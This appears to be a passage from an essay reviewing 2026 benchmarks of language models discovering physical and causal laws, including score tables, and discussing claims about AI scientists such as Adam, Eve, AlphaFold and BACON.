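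In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks built from 118 scientific problems with published formulas. In one setting, the model looked for a formula that fit real data. In the other, the researchers altered the structure of the published formula, for example by adding a term for how rock absorbs an earthquake's energy over distance, and the model had to find the altered law by querying a simulator.

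| Model | Fit to real data (best published formula = 50) | Recovery of the altered law (published part only = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 58.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 33.5 |

GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of cases. The researchers had checked which published formulas the models could write down before seeing any data. GPT-6 still recovered the complete law for 39% of the 46 formulas that none of the models could write down, so memory of the published formula probably doesn't explain its success.

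Memory helped the models recover the published part. On average, they recovered it in 92% of cases when every model knew the formula and in 61% when none did, but they recovered the complete law in only 12% to 13% of cases either way. For the law of how light fades as it passes through a substance, all fourteen models found the published part, but none found the complete altered law.

GPT-6's lead over GPT-5.5 suggests that the results from *DiscoverPhysics*, which predate GPT-6, may understate what the best models can do. But Huang and colleagues give the models all the variables, so a new law is a new relation between known quantities. In one task using real nuclear physics data, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Physicists often interpret such a peak as a sign of a short-lived state, so a reader who trusted the formula might have posited a nonexistent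 state, much as astronomers once posited the planet Vulcan.

Some tests of causal discovery have the same limit. *ACED-Bench* (2026) gives a model the name, description and possible values of each variable and asks it to find how the variables affect one another. *CausaLab* (2026) generates a new set of causes for the properties of simulated crystals in every episode, so a model can't score well by repeating common causal claims.

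### What the prompts and tools supply

In *DiscoverPhysics*, the researchers tell the model in the prompt that the laws may differ from ours. A fitting tool can find the best values for the constants in a proposed formula, and the researchers refit up to five constants before scoring the final program. The model itself chooses the experiments and the form of the law.

To measure how much the choice of experiments matters, Wiemann and colleagues picked the particles' starting positions at random instead of letting the models choose them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments, whereas the open models did about equally well with either. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving with more rounds. GPT-5.5's predictions did too, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round. The researchers think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust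 the constants.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) also gives the language model a store of experience from nine of these worlds before testing the system on another. The system's score therefore measures both the store and the language model.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places models in a world with altered physical laws, where they can handle objects and build tools, but gives them no research task and no hint about those laws. Only one of twelve models made any discoveries. The models' position seems closer to that of the astronomers who first noticed Uranus straying from its predicted orbit, since nobody had told those astronomers that there was a puzzle. The result also suggests that some of the success in other tests comes from mentioning the puzzle in the prompt.

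### Claims about AI scientists

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King calls Adam, a robot he helped to build, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. He also says that progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

King's point that people set the terms in which predictive models work applies even to AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind network that made it possible to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart adds that a network gives scientists an explanation only if it contains one, and that they typically can't tell whether it does. Language models partly avoid this difficulty because they can write explanations down, but a written explanation needn't match whatever produces the predictions. In *DiscoverPhysics*, GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction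 error, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave better explanations.

There is also evidence that AI scientists often reach results without reasoning as scientists should. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of reasoning records from eight scientific fields. The systems ignored evidence in 68% of the records, and only 26% showed them revising a belief because it had been refuted. Reasoning this way is poorly suited to finding unobservable entities, which often first show up as small errors in a theory that otherwise works.

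None of the discoveries that King describes clearly involves a new kind of unobservable entity. Adam tested hypotheses about what particular yeast genes do, but biologists had posited genes long before. Adam's successor, Eve, searched for promising drugs among chemical compounds. AlphaFold predicts new structures for a known kind of molecule. These can all be valuable discoveries, and some resemble the discovery of Neptune in establishing new facts about a known kind of thing.

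BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s, could in principle produce new quantities by searching for ratios, products and differences of measured quantities that stay constant. A search like this could find specific gravity, but Hempel's point that it can be replaced with the measured quantities would still apply. BACON was also known for rediscovering laws scientists already had.

King defines an AI scientist as a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its theories with some autonomy. Like most human scientists, a machine could meet that definition for years without introducing a new kind of entity.
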